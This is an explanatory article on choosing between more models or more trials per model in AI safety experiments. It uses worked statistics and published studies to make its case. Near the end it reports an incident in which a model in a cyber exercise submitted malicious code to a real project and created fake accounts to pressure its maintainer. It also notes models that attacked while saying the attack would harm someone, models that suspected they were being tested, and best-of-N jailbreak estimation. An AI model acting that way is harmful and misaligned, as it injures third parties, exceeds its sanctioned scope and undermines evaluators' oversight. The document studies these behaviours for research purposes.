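# Number of models versus trials per model in AI safety experiments

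## Two ways to make an AI safety experiment larger

In many AI safety experiments, researchers put a language model in a situation where it could do something harmful, such as leaking a file or deceiving a user, and record whether it does. They repeat this many times because the same model can respond differently to the same prompt. They usually test several models too, because models differ. Extra money can therefore go into more models or more runs of each model. Multilevel power analysis is the part of statistics that compares these two options. Statisticians developed it for studies of pupils in schools and patients in clinics, where researchers face the same choice, such as whether to add more schools or more pupils from each school.

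### An invented experiment

Suppose a team wants to know whether a warning makes an AI agent less likely to take a harmful action. The agent works through an office task with access to email and files, and one of the actions open to it would break a rule. In half of the runs the team adds a sentence of warning to the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user writes to it). The budget covers 2,000 runs, and the team is weighing two designs:

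- 4 models with 500 runs each, 250 with the warning and 250 without
- 40 models with 50 runs each, 25 with the warning and 25 without

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) gave six models simulated workplace tools and counted how often each tried to make a forbidden call. The study ran every scenario with a neutral system prompt, one with an added safety paragraph, and one that encouraged tool use. Each configuration ran only three times. The 17,420 usable runs came from combining the six models with 54 scenarios and several other settings.

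A **trial** is one response or agent run from one model under one condition. A **condition** is one version of the set-up, which the experimenters vary on purpose, here "warning" or "no warning". J is the number of models and n is the number of trials per model across both conditions, so J × n is 2,000 in both designs.

The **effect** is how much the condition changes the outcome. If a model takes the harmful action in 20% of trials without the warning and 10% with it, the effect is a drop of 10 percentage points. These are the true rates, which would require endless trials to measure exactly. An experiment only estimates the effect, and the **standard error** measures how far such an estimate typically is from the true value. For a single model with these rates, the standard error is about 3.2 points with 500 trials and 10 points with 50.

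A **95% confidence interval** extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate. If the estimate is 10 points, the interval runs from about 4 to 16 points with 500 trials, and from about −10 to 30 with 50 trials. The second range includes zero, which would mean the warning has no effect, and negative values, which would mean it backfires. The 95% describes the method over the long run. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that 95% of the intervals researchers compute this way in valid applications will contain the true effect. If the analysis rests on a false assumption about the data, the 95% no longer holds.

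**Power** is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Here, "detects" means that the 95% interval excludes zero. For the 10-point effect on one model, power is about 88% with 500 trials and about 17% with 50. The same calculation can also give the smallest effect that a study could reliably detect, given the number of trials and the error rates. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls this the minimum detectable effect. At the usual target of 80% power and a starting rate of 20%, it is a drop of about 9 points for a model with 500 trials. A model with 50 trials has no minimum detectable effect, because power would be below 80% even if the warning stopped the harmful action completely.

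Rare behaviour makes all of this harder. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers two models with harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. Detecting the difference with 80% power in a two-sided test takes about 4,670 prompts per model, so testing just one model would take more than twice the hypothetical budget.

For any single model, 500 trials are far better than 50. When results are pooled across models, the two designs are equally precise if every trial counts equally and all 2,000 are independent evidence, whichever models they come from. For most questions about models, the trials aren't independent in this way. Each design has 1,000 trials with the warning and 1,000 without, so under those assumptions the standard error of the overall effect is about 1.6 points in both.

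### Why repeated answers from one model count for less

The data vary in two ways. **Within-model variance** (σ²) is how much trials of the same model under the same condition vary. For a yes-or-no outcome, it follows from the rate, so a model that misbehaves 20% of the time has a within-model variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls the randomness of its output, reduces this variance. However, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) notes that answers can differ between calls even at a temperature of zero. **Between-model variance** is how much the true rates of different models vary. One model may have a true rate of 2% and another 40%, and running more trials on either won't change that difference.

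Running more trials per model averages away the within-model noise, but it does not reduce the error that comes from which models the team happened to pick. Suppose one of the four models is unusually reckless. All 500 of its trials reflect that recklessness, and they make up a quarter of the data. Each trial may be a fresh draw from that model's distribution of outputs, so together they estimate its rate precisely. But they all come from the same weights and training history, so as evidence about other models they are closer to one observation than to 500. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes a researcher who collects 1,000 completions from one model and analyses them as 1,000 independent participants, an error that makes the confidence intervals artificially narrow.

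Statisticians call this pseudoreplication. The remedy starts with identifying the independent unit, which Lin argues is the model in a comparison across several models. Someone who runs each model 20 times and averages the answers has 20 observations per model but only one data point per model for the comparison. Similarly, a psycholinguist who has one participant read 40 sentences gets 40 observations but still has only one participant.

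How much the repeated trials lose depends on how alike they are. The **intraclass correlation** (ρ) measures this as the share of the total variance that lies between models:

ρ = between-model variance / (between-model variance + within-model variance)

If all models have the same true rate, ρ is 0. If every model always gives the same answer and models differ only from each other, ρ is 1. The **design effect** then gives the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an average:

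design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Even a small ρ can greatly increase the standard error when n is large, because the two are multiplied together. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, which covers medical trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment, gives an example with ρ = 0.01. The standard error grows by 4% with 10 observations per group and by 41% with 100, and it more than triples with 1,000.

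In the invented experiment, suppose for simplicity that the team runs all 2,000 trials without the warning and wants to estimate only the average harmful-action rate across models of this kind. Suppose also that this average is 20% and ρ is 0.1, so the models' true rates have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Dividing 2,000 by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative.

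| Design | Trials per model (n) | Design effect | Worth in independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 models | 500 | 50.9 | about 39 |
| 40 models | 50 | 5.9 | about 339 |

If ρ were 1, the 2,000 trials would be worth only 4 or 40 independent observations, one per model. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* similarly notes that if all the patients in a practice were identical, measuring more than one of them would have no advantage.

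The 0.1 is an assumption, and real values can be higher. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ρ = 0.361 for one measure of hallucination, on a scale suited to yes-or-no outcomes, from 1,728 trials on six models. It cautions that six models give only a very rough estimate of the between-model variance.

### Baseline rates and effects

The table above concerns a **baseline rate**, meaning how often a model misbehaves when nobody has intervened. The team in the example wanted to know how much the warning changes that rate, and the design effect for the baseline rate does not carry over to the change.

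The team runs both conditions on every model, so each model serves as its own comparison. A reckless model is reckless with and without the warning, so subtracting one rate from the other removes that recklessness from the comparison. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power* (Aarts, Dolan and colleagues, 2015) describes the same design in neuroscience, where researchers treat some of a mouse's neurons with a growth factor and leave others untreated. Mice differ in how fast their neurons grow, but comparing neurons within each mouse removes that difference. In this design, the intraclass correlation does not affect power if the treatment works equally well in every mouse and the analysis allows for the differences between mice.

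The treatment may not work equally well in every mouse, though, or in every model. The remaining variance is the **effect variance** (τ²), which is how much the true effect of a condition differs from model to model. For treatments tested at many clinics or schools, Raudenbush and Liu (2000), in *Statistical Power and Optimal Design for Multisite Randomized Trials*, likewise separated the variance of the sites' average outcomes from the variance of the sites' treatment effects. Their set-up is the same as the invented experiment, with sites in place of models.

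Two sets of made-up true rates show how much the variances can differ. In both, the warning lowers the rate of harmful actions by 10 percentage points on average.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baselines differ, effects equal** | | | | |
| Without warning | 12% | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| With warning | 2% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| **Baselines equal, effects differ** | | | | |
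| Without warning | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| With warning | 0% | 5% | 15% | 20% |

In the upper set of rates, the models differ widely, but the warning has the same effect on each, so testing any one of them would show the warning's effect on the others. In the lower set, the models have the same rate without the warning but respond to it differently, so the measured effect depends heavily on which models a team tests. A team that tested only A and B would report a drop of 17.5 points, and a team that tested only C and D would report a drop of 2.5.

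Most safety experiments run every condition on every model. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did so with ten models, and Cartagena and Teixeira did so with six. In such experiments τ² matters most, and a large spread in baseline rates is only indirect evidence about it. Rates cannot fall below zero, so an intervention could cut misbehavior by 10 percentage points in the *AM-Bench* model with the highest rate, 62.1%, but not in the one with the lowest, 0.2%. When effects are measured in percentage points, very uneven baselines will therefore usually bring some variance in effects.

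Ignoring effect variance produces too many false positives. Aarts and colleagues simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect on average but helped in some clusters and hurt in others, then ran an ordinary t test on the individual observations. The test should have given a false positive 5% of the time, but it did so about 20% to 50% of the time, depending on how much the effect varied and how many observations each cluster held. More observations per cluster made it worse, because the calculated standard error kept shrinking while the uncertainty from sampling a limited number of clusters did not. The pooled standard error of 1.6 points in the invented experiment leaves out the same uncertainty. A multilevel model that lets the effect vary between clusters and a simple paired test on each cluster's averages both kept false positives at 5%.

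### Three kinds of claim

Whether the fault matters depends on what the team wants to say afterwards. "Language models heed the warning" could mean at least three things.

**This model does X.** The claim is about one named model, perhaps one that a company is about to release. The only relevant uncertainty is within-model variance, and the trials on that model are independent evidence about it.

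**Some models do X.** One clear case is enough to support the weak form of this claim, but the stronger form is about prevalence, the share of models that show the effect. *Bayesian inference of population prevalence* (Ince, Paton and colleagues, 2021) shows that an effect can be common among individuals even when the average effect is zero. The paper simulated 50 participants with 500 trials each, drawing their individual effects from a distribution centred on zero. A test of the average correctly found no effect, but 32 of the 50 participants showed a significant effect, some in each direction. The estimated prevalence was 62%, with an interval from 47% to 76%. That figure is the share of people who would show a significant effect in a test with 500 trials, so it would usually be lower with fewer trials. The method also applies to machines, and *Within-participant statistics for cognitive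 science* lists deep neural networks among the things the method can sample.

**Models in general do X.** This claim covers all models of some kind, including those that nobody tested. It is usually about the average effect, and to support it the analysis has to count differences between models as part of the noise. If the analysis treats the tested models as a fixed set, its results apply only to that set, as *Statistical inferences under the Null hypothesis* explains for the human subjects of brain-imaging studies. Raudenbush and Liu point out that a treatment with a small average benefit may help at some sites and harm at others, and that the average becomes less interesting the more the effect varies.

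Researchers disagree on whether to treat the language models they test as a sample from a broader population or as a fixed set. The hallucination study with six models re-ran its main analyses with the models as a sample, to check that its conclusions held. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats models as fixed, on the grounds that researchers usually choose their judge models (the models that grade other models' answers) deliberately and do not want to generalize to a population of them. Both positions are reasonable, but it is a problem when a team analyses its models as a fixed set and then writes "language models do X" in the abstract. Lin would rule that sentence out altogether for studies with fewer than about five independent models, because their results describe only the models tested, however many trials were run.

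## The case for testing more models

A claim about models in general usually concerns the average effect across models. The case for spending the budget on more models comes from calculating the uncertainty in that average.

### How uncertain an average effect is

In the hypothetical experiment, each model gets n trials, half with the warning and half without. The average of k independent trials has variance σ²/k, so a model's measured harmful-action rate in one condition has variance σ²/(n/2), or 2σ²/n.

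A model's measured effect is the difference between its two rates. The errors in those rates are independent, so their variances add, and the measured effect has a variance of 4σ²/n around the model's true effect.

The model's true effect also differs from the average over all models, and the variance of that difference is τ². It has nothing to do with luck in the trials, so the variances add again. The measured effect of a randomly chosen model therefore varies around the population average with a variance of τ² + 4σ²/n. Averaging over J independent models divides this by J:

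variance of the average effect = (τ² + 4σ²/n) / J

Raudenbush and Liu derive the same expression, with trial sites in place of models. Multiplying it out separates two sources of error:

variance of the average effect = τ²/J + 4σ²/(nJ)

τ²/J is the error from having picked these models and not others. 4σ²/(nJ) is the error from randomness in the trials, and since nJ is the total number of trials, it doesn't depend on how the team splits them. 2,000 trials give the same trial error on 4 models as on 40. The split only affects τ²/J, which falls with every model the team adds.

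Running more trials on the same models therefore hits a floor. The trial error shrinks towards zero, but τ²/J stays where it was.

Suppose the warning lowers the average harmful-action rate from 20% to 10%, and τ is 5 percentage points. The drop is then between 5 and 15 points in about two-thirds of models. The within-model variance, averaged over the two conditions, is 0.125. The table gives variances in squared percentage points.

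| Design | Total trials | Model error (τ²/J) | Trial error (4σ²/(nJ)) | Standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 models × 500 trials | 2,000 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 3.0 points |
| 4 models × 5,000 trials | 20,000 | 6.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 points |
| 40 models × 50 trials | 2,000 | 0.625 | 2.5 | 1.8 points |

Running 20,000 trials on four models gives a less precise average than spreading 2,000 trials over 40 models.

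The two errors are equal when n = 4σ²/τ², which is 200 trials per model here. Beyond that point, adding trials can't cut the variance by more than half. The threshold falls quickly as τ grows, to 50 trials if τ were 10 points instead of 5.

The case for adding models depends on τ² being greater than zero. If the warning worked equally well on every model, both designs with 2,000 trials would have the pooled analysis's standard error of 1.6 points. Taken literally, the formula also favours 1,000 models with two trials each, but real teams use far fewer because each model adds overhead and many models are closely related.

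### Power with 4 models and with 80

To test whether the average effect differs from zero, Raudenbush and Liu estimate the effect at each site (here, each model), average the estimates, and divide the squared average by its estimated variance. This ratio is an F statistic with 1 and J − 1 degrees of freedom, where J is the number of sites. The J − 1 is roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind the estimated variance, and it does not depend on the number of trials. When every model has the same number of trials, the test is the same as an ordinary t test on J numbers, one measured effect per model.

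The power of the test depends on those degrees of freedom and on the **noncentrality parameter** (λ), which is the squared true effect divided by the variance of its estimate. With δ for the true average effect:

λ = Jδ² / (τ² + 4σ²/n)

The square root of λ is the number of standard errors between the true effect and zero. If there is no effect, λ is 0, and the test gives a false positive 5% of the time.

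Raudenbush and Liu compared two ways of enlarging a trial to 1,600 people. One kept 4 sites and raised the number of people per site to 400, and the other kept 20 people per site and raised the number of sites to 80. With 20 people per site, statistical power climbs towards 100% as sites are added. With 4 sites, it levels off below 100% as people are added, unless the effect is the same at every site.

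They measured effects in units of the within-site standard deviation, so σ² is 1. An effect of 0.2 is small by the usual convention, and they tentatively call a τ² of 0.10 medium. For an outcome like the one in the invented experiment, these values correspond to an average effect of about 7 percentage points and a standard deviation between models of about 11 points.

With 80 models and 20 trials each, 4σ²/n is 0.2. Adding τ² gives 0.3, and dividing by 80 gives a variance of 0.00375, so λ is 0.04/0.00375, or about 10.7. With 4 models and 400 trials each, 4σ²/n is only 0.01, but the variance is 0.11/4 = 0.0275, and λ is about 1.5. The designs in between, all with 1,600 trials, fill in the picture:

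| Design | Standard error | λ | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 models × 400 trials | 0.166 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 8 models × 200 trials | 0.122 | 2.7 | 29% |
| 16 models × 100 trials | 0.094 | 4.6 | 52% |
| 40 models × 40 trials | 0.071 | 8.0 | 79% |
| 80 models × 20 trials | 0.061 | 10.7 | 90% |

The 4-model design is already close to the maximum power it could reach with unlimited trials, which is only about 15%. For a larger effect of 0.5, which counts as medium, power rises to about 54% with 4 models and 400 trials each, but it exceeds 99% with 80 models and 20 trials each.

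Adding models also has diminishing returns. Going from 4 to 16 models adds 38 percentage points of power, while going from 40 to 80 adds 11. The two sources of error are equal at 40 models in this example, and adding more models reduces only one of them because the total number of trials is fixed.

### The extra penalty for very few models

The 4-model design is weak partly because of the t test. The team doesn't know the standard error of the average effect, so it has to estimate it from the spread of the J measured effects. With three models, the effects may be close together by chance, which would make the average look far more certain than it is. To compensate, the t test uses a larger critical value, the number of standard errors by which the estimate must differ from zero. The critical value is about two only when there are many models.

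| Models | Critical t value | Half-width of the 95% interval, in standard deviations of the measured effects |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47 |
| 40 | 2.02 | 0.32 |

Going from three models to five halves the width of the confidence interval. The larger sample alone would narrow it by only about 23%, and the rest comes from the smaller critical value. Most of the extra width caused by a large critical value is gone by ten models, and by 20 the remainder hardly matters.

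In the invented experiment with τ at 5 points, the 4-model design has a standard error of 3.0 points, a critical value of 3.18 and power of about 62%. A typical interval around an estimate of 10 points would run from about 0.6 to 19.4. With 40 models, the interval would run from about 6.4 to 13.6 and power would be close to 100%. Pooling all 2,000 trials and ignoring which model each came from would give an interval of roughly 7 to 13 for either design, which is about right for 40 models but only about a third of the correct width for 4.

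The t test also assumes that true effects follow roughly a bell curve across models. Three models are too few to check this assumption, and one unusual model can dominate the result. The usual cluster-robust standard errors, which correct for grouped data, are reliable only when there are many groups, or clusters. When there are few, Lin recommends bias-corrected methods or sensitivity analyses instead. Lin also asks researchers to report the number of clusters and the intraclass correlation so that readers can judge for themselves. Lin's cut-off of about five models is a rule of thumb rather than a sharp threshold, but it does fall in the part of the table where the values change quickly.

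### Claims about kinds of model

Safety researchers often want to know whether a trait such as a model's size, developer or training affects its behavior, and the number of models matters even more for these questions. A team can test the same model with and without a warning in the prompt, but it usually can't make the same model both large and small, so it has to compare different models.

Suppose half of the models are of one kind and half of another, and the question is whether a warning works better on one kind. For two kinds of trial site, Raudenbush and Liu show that the variance of the difference is four times the variance of the overall average:

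variance of the difference between kinds = 4(τ² + 4σ²/n) / J

Here τ² is the variance in effects that remains among models of the same kind. In the worked example, 80 models with 20 trials each give 90% power to detect an average effect of 0.2. If τ² within each kind is still 0.10, the same 80 models give only about 36% power to detect a difference of 0.2 between kinds. Matching the λ of the first test would take 320 models.

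Comparing baseline rates between kinds of model is harder still, because differences between models no longer cancel out. *Statistical Analysis and Optimal Design for Cluster Randomized Trials* (Raudenbush, 1997) treats the equivalent problem in trials that assign whole schools or clinics to a treatment. The variance of the difference is 4 × (between-model variance + σ²/n)/J, so the full spread in baseline rates counts as noise.

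Suppose a developer has trained half of its models with a new safety method and wants to know whether they misbehave less. If the average misbehaviour rate is 20% and ρ is 0.1, as before, comparing two models with two others, with 500 trials per model, gives a standard error of about 12.8 percentage points. Comparing 20 models with 20 others, with 50 trials per model, gives about 4.3 points. With four models, the developer could not reliably detect even a method that stopped the misbehaviour entirely.

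Raudenbush quotes a statistician's 1978 judgement that analysing a trial that assigned clusters as if it had assigned individuals is "an exercise in self-deception". He also describes a partial remedy for researchers who can't add clusters: adjusting for an earlier measurement that predicts which clusters will score high, which removes part of the between-cluster variance. When the clusters are models, that measurement might be each model's misbehaviour rate on an unrelated test.

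#### Persuasion and model size

A study of political persuasion shows how a trait claim can stay uncertain despite a very large number of trials. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), UK adults talked with one of 19 language models that tried to change their minds on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. The persuasive effect was the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The three experiments had 76,977 participants in total, or 42,357 different people, since some took part more than once. Each conversation counts as a trial here.

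The researchers tested whether larger models persuade better, measuring size by the computation used in a model's initial training. They estimated the persuasive effect of each of 17 models, leaving out versions they had trained specifically to persuade, and fitted a line through the estimates. The slope is the extra points of persuasion for each tenfold increase in training computation.

They fitted the line separately for two groups of models. The first group was openly available models that they gave the same additional training for conversation, so that the models differed mainly in size. The second was models such as GPT-4o and Grok-3, which companies had tuned in their own, mostly undisclosed ways.

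| | Uniformly tuned | Developer-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 10 | 7 |
| Estimates (some models were in two experiments) | 12 | 10 |
| Largest model's training computation relative to the smallest | about 5,000 times | about 360 times |
| Slope | +1.83 | +0.32 |
| 95% interval | 1.42 to 2.25 | −1.18 to 1.85 |
| Standard error of the slope | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Standard error from sampling people alone | about 0.13 | about 0.24 |

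The last row is a rough estimate, based on the published standard errors for each model, of the uncertainty that would remain if every model lay exactly on the line and the only noise came from which people took part. For the developer-tuned models, sampling people accounts for only about a tenth of the variance of the slope. With unlimited participants, the standard error would have fallen from 0.76 to about 0.72.

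The interval for the developer-tuned group is 3.6 times as wide as the other group's. The smaller number of estimates accounts for a factor of only about 1.1. The narrower range of sizes accounts for a factor of about 1.6, because a line is harder to estimate precisely when its points are close together. The remaining factor of about 2 arises because developer-tuned models scatter further from the line and there are fewer of them to estimate that scatter from.

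The mix of models mattered more than their number, and both mattered much more than the number of people. For example, two versions of GPT-4o had the same estimated training computation, but the March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. That is more than the 3.2 points that the line through all 17 models predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation. Grok-3 had roughly 12 times the estimated computation of either version but scored below the newer one.

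If the scatter and the range of sizes stayed the same, matching the precision of the uniformly tuned group would take roughly 90 developer-tuned models instead of 7. The researchers got that precision with only ten models by giving them all the same basic tuning. But the result applies to models tuned that way, and the public mostly uses models that companies have tuned. The sizes of the proprietary models are outside estimates, and errors in them would tend to flatten the slope. The evidence that the two slopes differ is fairly weak, with an interval for the difference that runs from −2.72 to −0.11.

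Hackenburg and colleagues rightly fitted the line to one estimate per model in each experiment, so the interval reflects the variation between models. If they had treated participants as the independent units, the interval for developer-tuned models would have been about half a point either side of the estimate, roughly three times too narrow.

### What the average says about a single model

When τ², the variance between models, is large, a team needs more models to estimate the average, even though that average describes any one model less accurately. Raudenbush and Liu call this somewhat ironic.

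In the worked example, the average effect is 0.2 and the variance between models (τ²) is 0.10, so the effect would go in the opposite direction in about 26% of models if effects follow a bell curve. The design with 80 models and 20 trials each would typically give a 95% interval of about 0.08 to 0.32 for the average effect, but the 95% interval for the true effect in the next model would run from about −0.44 to 0.84. Testing thousands of models would shrink the interval for the average almost to zero width, but the interval for the next model would still run from about −0.42 to 0.82.

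Raudenbush and Liu treat a large τ² as a reason to look for the site traits that explain it. They caution that comparing sites by trait isn't an experiment, because researchers usually can't assign traits to sites at random. The persuasion study shows the same problem with models, since the size of developer-tuned models is confounded with everything else that companies do differently.

The persuasion research also includes an average that hides opposite effects. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight prompts, and the one that worked best told the model to pack its arguments with facts and evidence. It raised persuasion by 2.29 points over a basic prompt (interval 1.84 to 2.75). Unlike the slopes, this interval comes from regressions on individual participants, so it leaves out any variation in the prompt's effect between models.

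Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, reused the same prompt in an experiment with four newer models and 12,988 participants. They compared the share of participants who ended up supporting the position the model argued for with the share in a placebo group.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
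| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 points | 19.2 points | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 points | 18.2 points | +1.8 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 points | 15.6 points | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 points | 12.7 points | −4.4 |

The simple average of the four changes is −0.3 points, which alone would suggest that the prompt has no effect. Each change has a standard error of up to about 1.7 points, so the three small rises could be noise, but the drop for GPT-4.1 is probably too large to be. In a second experiment with newer models, the prompt again made OpenAI's model less persuasive.

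A t interval for the average over the four models runs from about −5 to +4 points. That range includes both a sizeable loss and the gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found, although the two studies measured persuasion differently. Testing more models would narrow the interval. To estimate the prompt's effect on GPT-4.1, a 4.4-point drop, more precisely, a researcher would need more conversations with that model.

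## The case for more trials on each model

Psychology has a long tradition of testing very few people very thoroughly. Its defenders think that an average over a population is often the wrong thing to estimate. In *Small is beautiful*, Smith and Little (2018) point to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who found his law of forgetting through a great many trials on himself, and to Gustav Fechner, whose law relating sensation to stimulus strength also came largely from self-experiments. Both laws have held up for more than a century. Vision researchers still often report data from two or three observers, and Smith and Little see no sign of a replication crisis in that field. Elsewhere in psychology, about two-thirds of 100 attempts to repeat published findings failed. They concede that famous old results are a biased sample, since small studies that led nowhere have been forgotten.

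Smith and Little's central argument is that each person who completes enough trials can be treated as a separate experiment. If the effect is clear in one person, testing the next person is a replication, so they call these designs "self-replicating". The same can hold for models. In the invented experiment, 500 trials give 88% power to detect the 10-point drop on a single model. If the warning works equally well on all four models, at least three of them would show a significant drop about 93% of the time. With 50 trials per model, power on each is 17%, so any single model's result is weak evidence.

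Smith and Little also object that psychologists rarely specify the population whose average they are estimating. The objection applies even more to AI. "Language models in general" could mean every model ever released, the ones in wide use this year, or the ones that companies will build next, and the average effect of a warning could differ between these groups. A claim about one named model doesn't have this ambiguity.

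But a few observers are enough in vision science partly because people see in much the same way. Smith and Little quote the vision scientist John Ross, who observed that differences between individuals tend to be small when measurements are precise. Language models may or may not respond this similarly to a warning.

### When trial noise matters more than differences between subjects

In *Power, Dominance, and Constraint*, Rouder and Haaf (2018) found that adding people to a psychology experiment increases statistical power more than adding trials does, which agrees with the calculations for models. However, when noise from trial to trial limits the study more than differences between people do, researchers can test fewer people with more trials each and lose little power.

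Rouder and Haaf expect this to be common because of what they call stochastic dominance, meaning that everyone's true effect is in the same direction. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the color a word is printed in, and the word may be the name of a different color. Plausibly, everyone is truly faster when the word and the color match. If nobody's effect is below zero and the average is only slightly above it, the effects can't vary much between people.

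If the effects across models follow a bell curve and about 98% of models respond in the same direction, τ is at most half the average effect. Suppose a weaker warning lowers the harmful-action rate from 20% to 18%, so that τ is at most 1 percentage point. The average effect has a standard error of about 1.8 points whether the team runs 4 models with 500 trials each or 40 models with 50. Neither design could reliably detect the drop. The team needs more trials, and it hardly matters which models they come from.

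This works less well for large effects. With a 10-point drop, the same rule allows a τ of 5 points, which gives the 4-model design a standard error of 3.0 points against 1.8 for the 40-model design. Dominance also allows a large τ when a few models account for most of the effect. If one model in four improves by 40 points and the rest don't change, no model gets worse and the average improvement is 10 points, but τ is about 17. Safety interventions could easily produce this pattern, because models that already behave well have little room to improve. In Chen and colleagues' persuasion experiment, the information prompt appeared to help three models slightly and clearly hurt the fourth, so dominance probably failed there.

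In the extreme case, τ is zero and only the total number of trials matters. A team that assumes this needs good evidence for it before the experiment. Pooling all 2,000 trials gives a 95% interval for the 10-point drop that extends about 3.1 points either side of the estimate. A t test on the four measured effects, which allows for differences between models, would typically give an interval extending about 5 points either side, even if the models' true effects are identical.

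Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020), in *Power Contours*, reanalysed eight datasets from psychology and neuroscience, covering reaction times, choices, visual thresholds and brain recordings. In all eight, the variance within participants (trial noise) was larger than the variance between them, so extra trials could raise power.

The benefit of more trials per person varied a lot between tasks. In an attention task with 38 people, the standard deviation was 151 milliseconds within a person and 41 between people, so the two sources of error are equal at about 14 trials per person. In a gambling task with 504 people, they are equal at about 10. For visual thresholds, real differences between people made up only about 13% of the variance in measured effects, even when every trial in the dataset was used.

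In the gambling task, raising the number of trials per person from 5 to 40 let the researchers halve the sample from 400 people to 200 with no loss of power. Going from 40 trials to 100 gained very little. The smaller sample needed 8,000 trials in total, compared with 2,000 for the larger one, so using fewer people makes sense only if recruiting them is much harder than running trials.

For a yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 20%, a single trial has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, and the effect of a warning is unlikely to vary that much between models. An AI safety team would therefore learn very little from finding that within-subject variance is larger than between-subject variance. It would be more useful to know how many trials per model make the two sources of error equal, which was 200 in the invented experiment.

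### When the claim is about one model

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, needed to explain the behavior of one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In July, it gave the model internet access and a cybersecurity exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

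If the 43 runs are independent, they put the true rate of unsanctioned actions in that test between about 11% and 35%. They don't show what would have stopped the model.

To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst run, starting just before the model submitted the code. A simulator without internet access responded to the model's actions. When a run gets too long for a model to process at once, software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They tested nine levels, from no additions to all 16 in steps of two, with 25 runs at each level, for a total of 225 runs on each of ten models.

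Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 additions. But with about four additions, it was already more likely than not to say, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Twenty-five runs per level are enough to show a contrast this large. Attacks in all 25 runs put the true rate above 89% with 95% confidence, while attacks in 3 of 25 put it between about 3% and 31%. Testing more models would not have narrowed either range. Järviniemi and colleagues did test other models, which showed that the problem wasn't unique to Mythos 5, but each model's result comes from its own 225 runs.

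Every run of the replay started from the same incident, so more runs would not show how a model behaves in other situations. More runs also can't remove the effect of how the questions were worded. When asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of seven models often said yes and attacked anyway in the replay. When asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between answers and behavior.

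To test whether the behavior was more general, the researchers ran eight models two to five times on each of 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of its 500 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in none of 300 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in none of 500.

### When the behavior is rare

A model that behaves well in every trial may still misbehave occasionally. If it misbehaves at rate p, the chance that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of this is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

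| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 100 trials without an incident, the true rate could still be 3%, which would mean 30,000 incidents in a million uses. GPT-5.5's 500 runs without an incident give an upper bound of 0.6% if the runs are independent. But they came from only 100 scenarios. If repeats of a scenario always ended the same way, the 500 runs would count as only 100, and the bound would be 3%. Some models also suspected that they were being tested for alignment, which could lower their measured rates no matter how many runs the researchers did.

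A company that wants to show that a particular model rarely misbehaves needs many trials on that model. In the 40-model design, each model gets only 50 trials, so a model that misbehaves in 1% of trials has a 61% chance of showing no misbehavior. With 500 trials, that chance is under 1%.

Spreading the trials across more models is better if the team only wants to know whether any model misbehaves. Suppose that one model in 40 misbehaves 1% of the time and the others never do. If the team picks models at random, the 40-model design has about a 33% chance of catching at least one incident. The 4-model design has about a 10% chance, because it usually won't include a bad model.

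#### Predicting the result of 1,000 attempts from 100

Researchers can sometimes estimate a risk at a scale larger than they can test. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, consider an attacker who repeats a harmful request until the model complies. They aim to estimate the share of requests that would succeed at least once in N attempts, for large N.

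Each request has its own chance of success per attempt. Their estimator, SABER, assumes that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. For large N, the share of requests that succeed at least once is then approximately:

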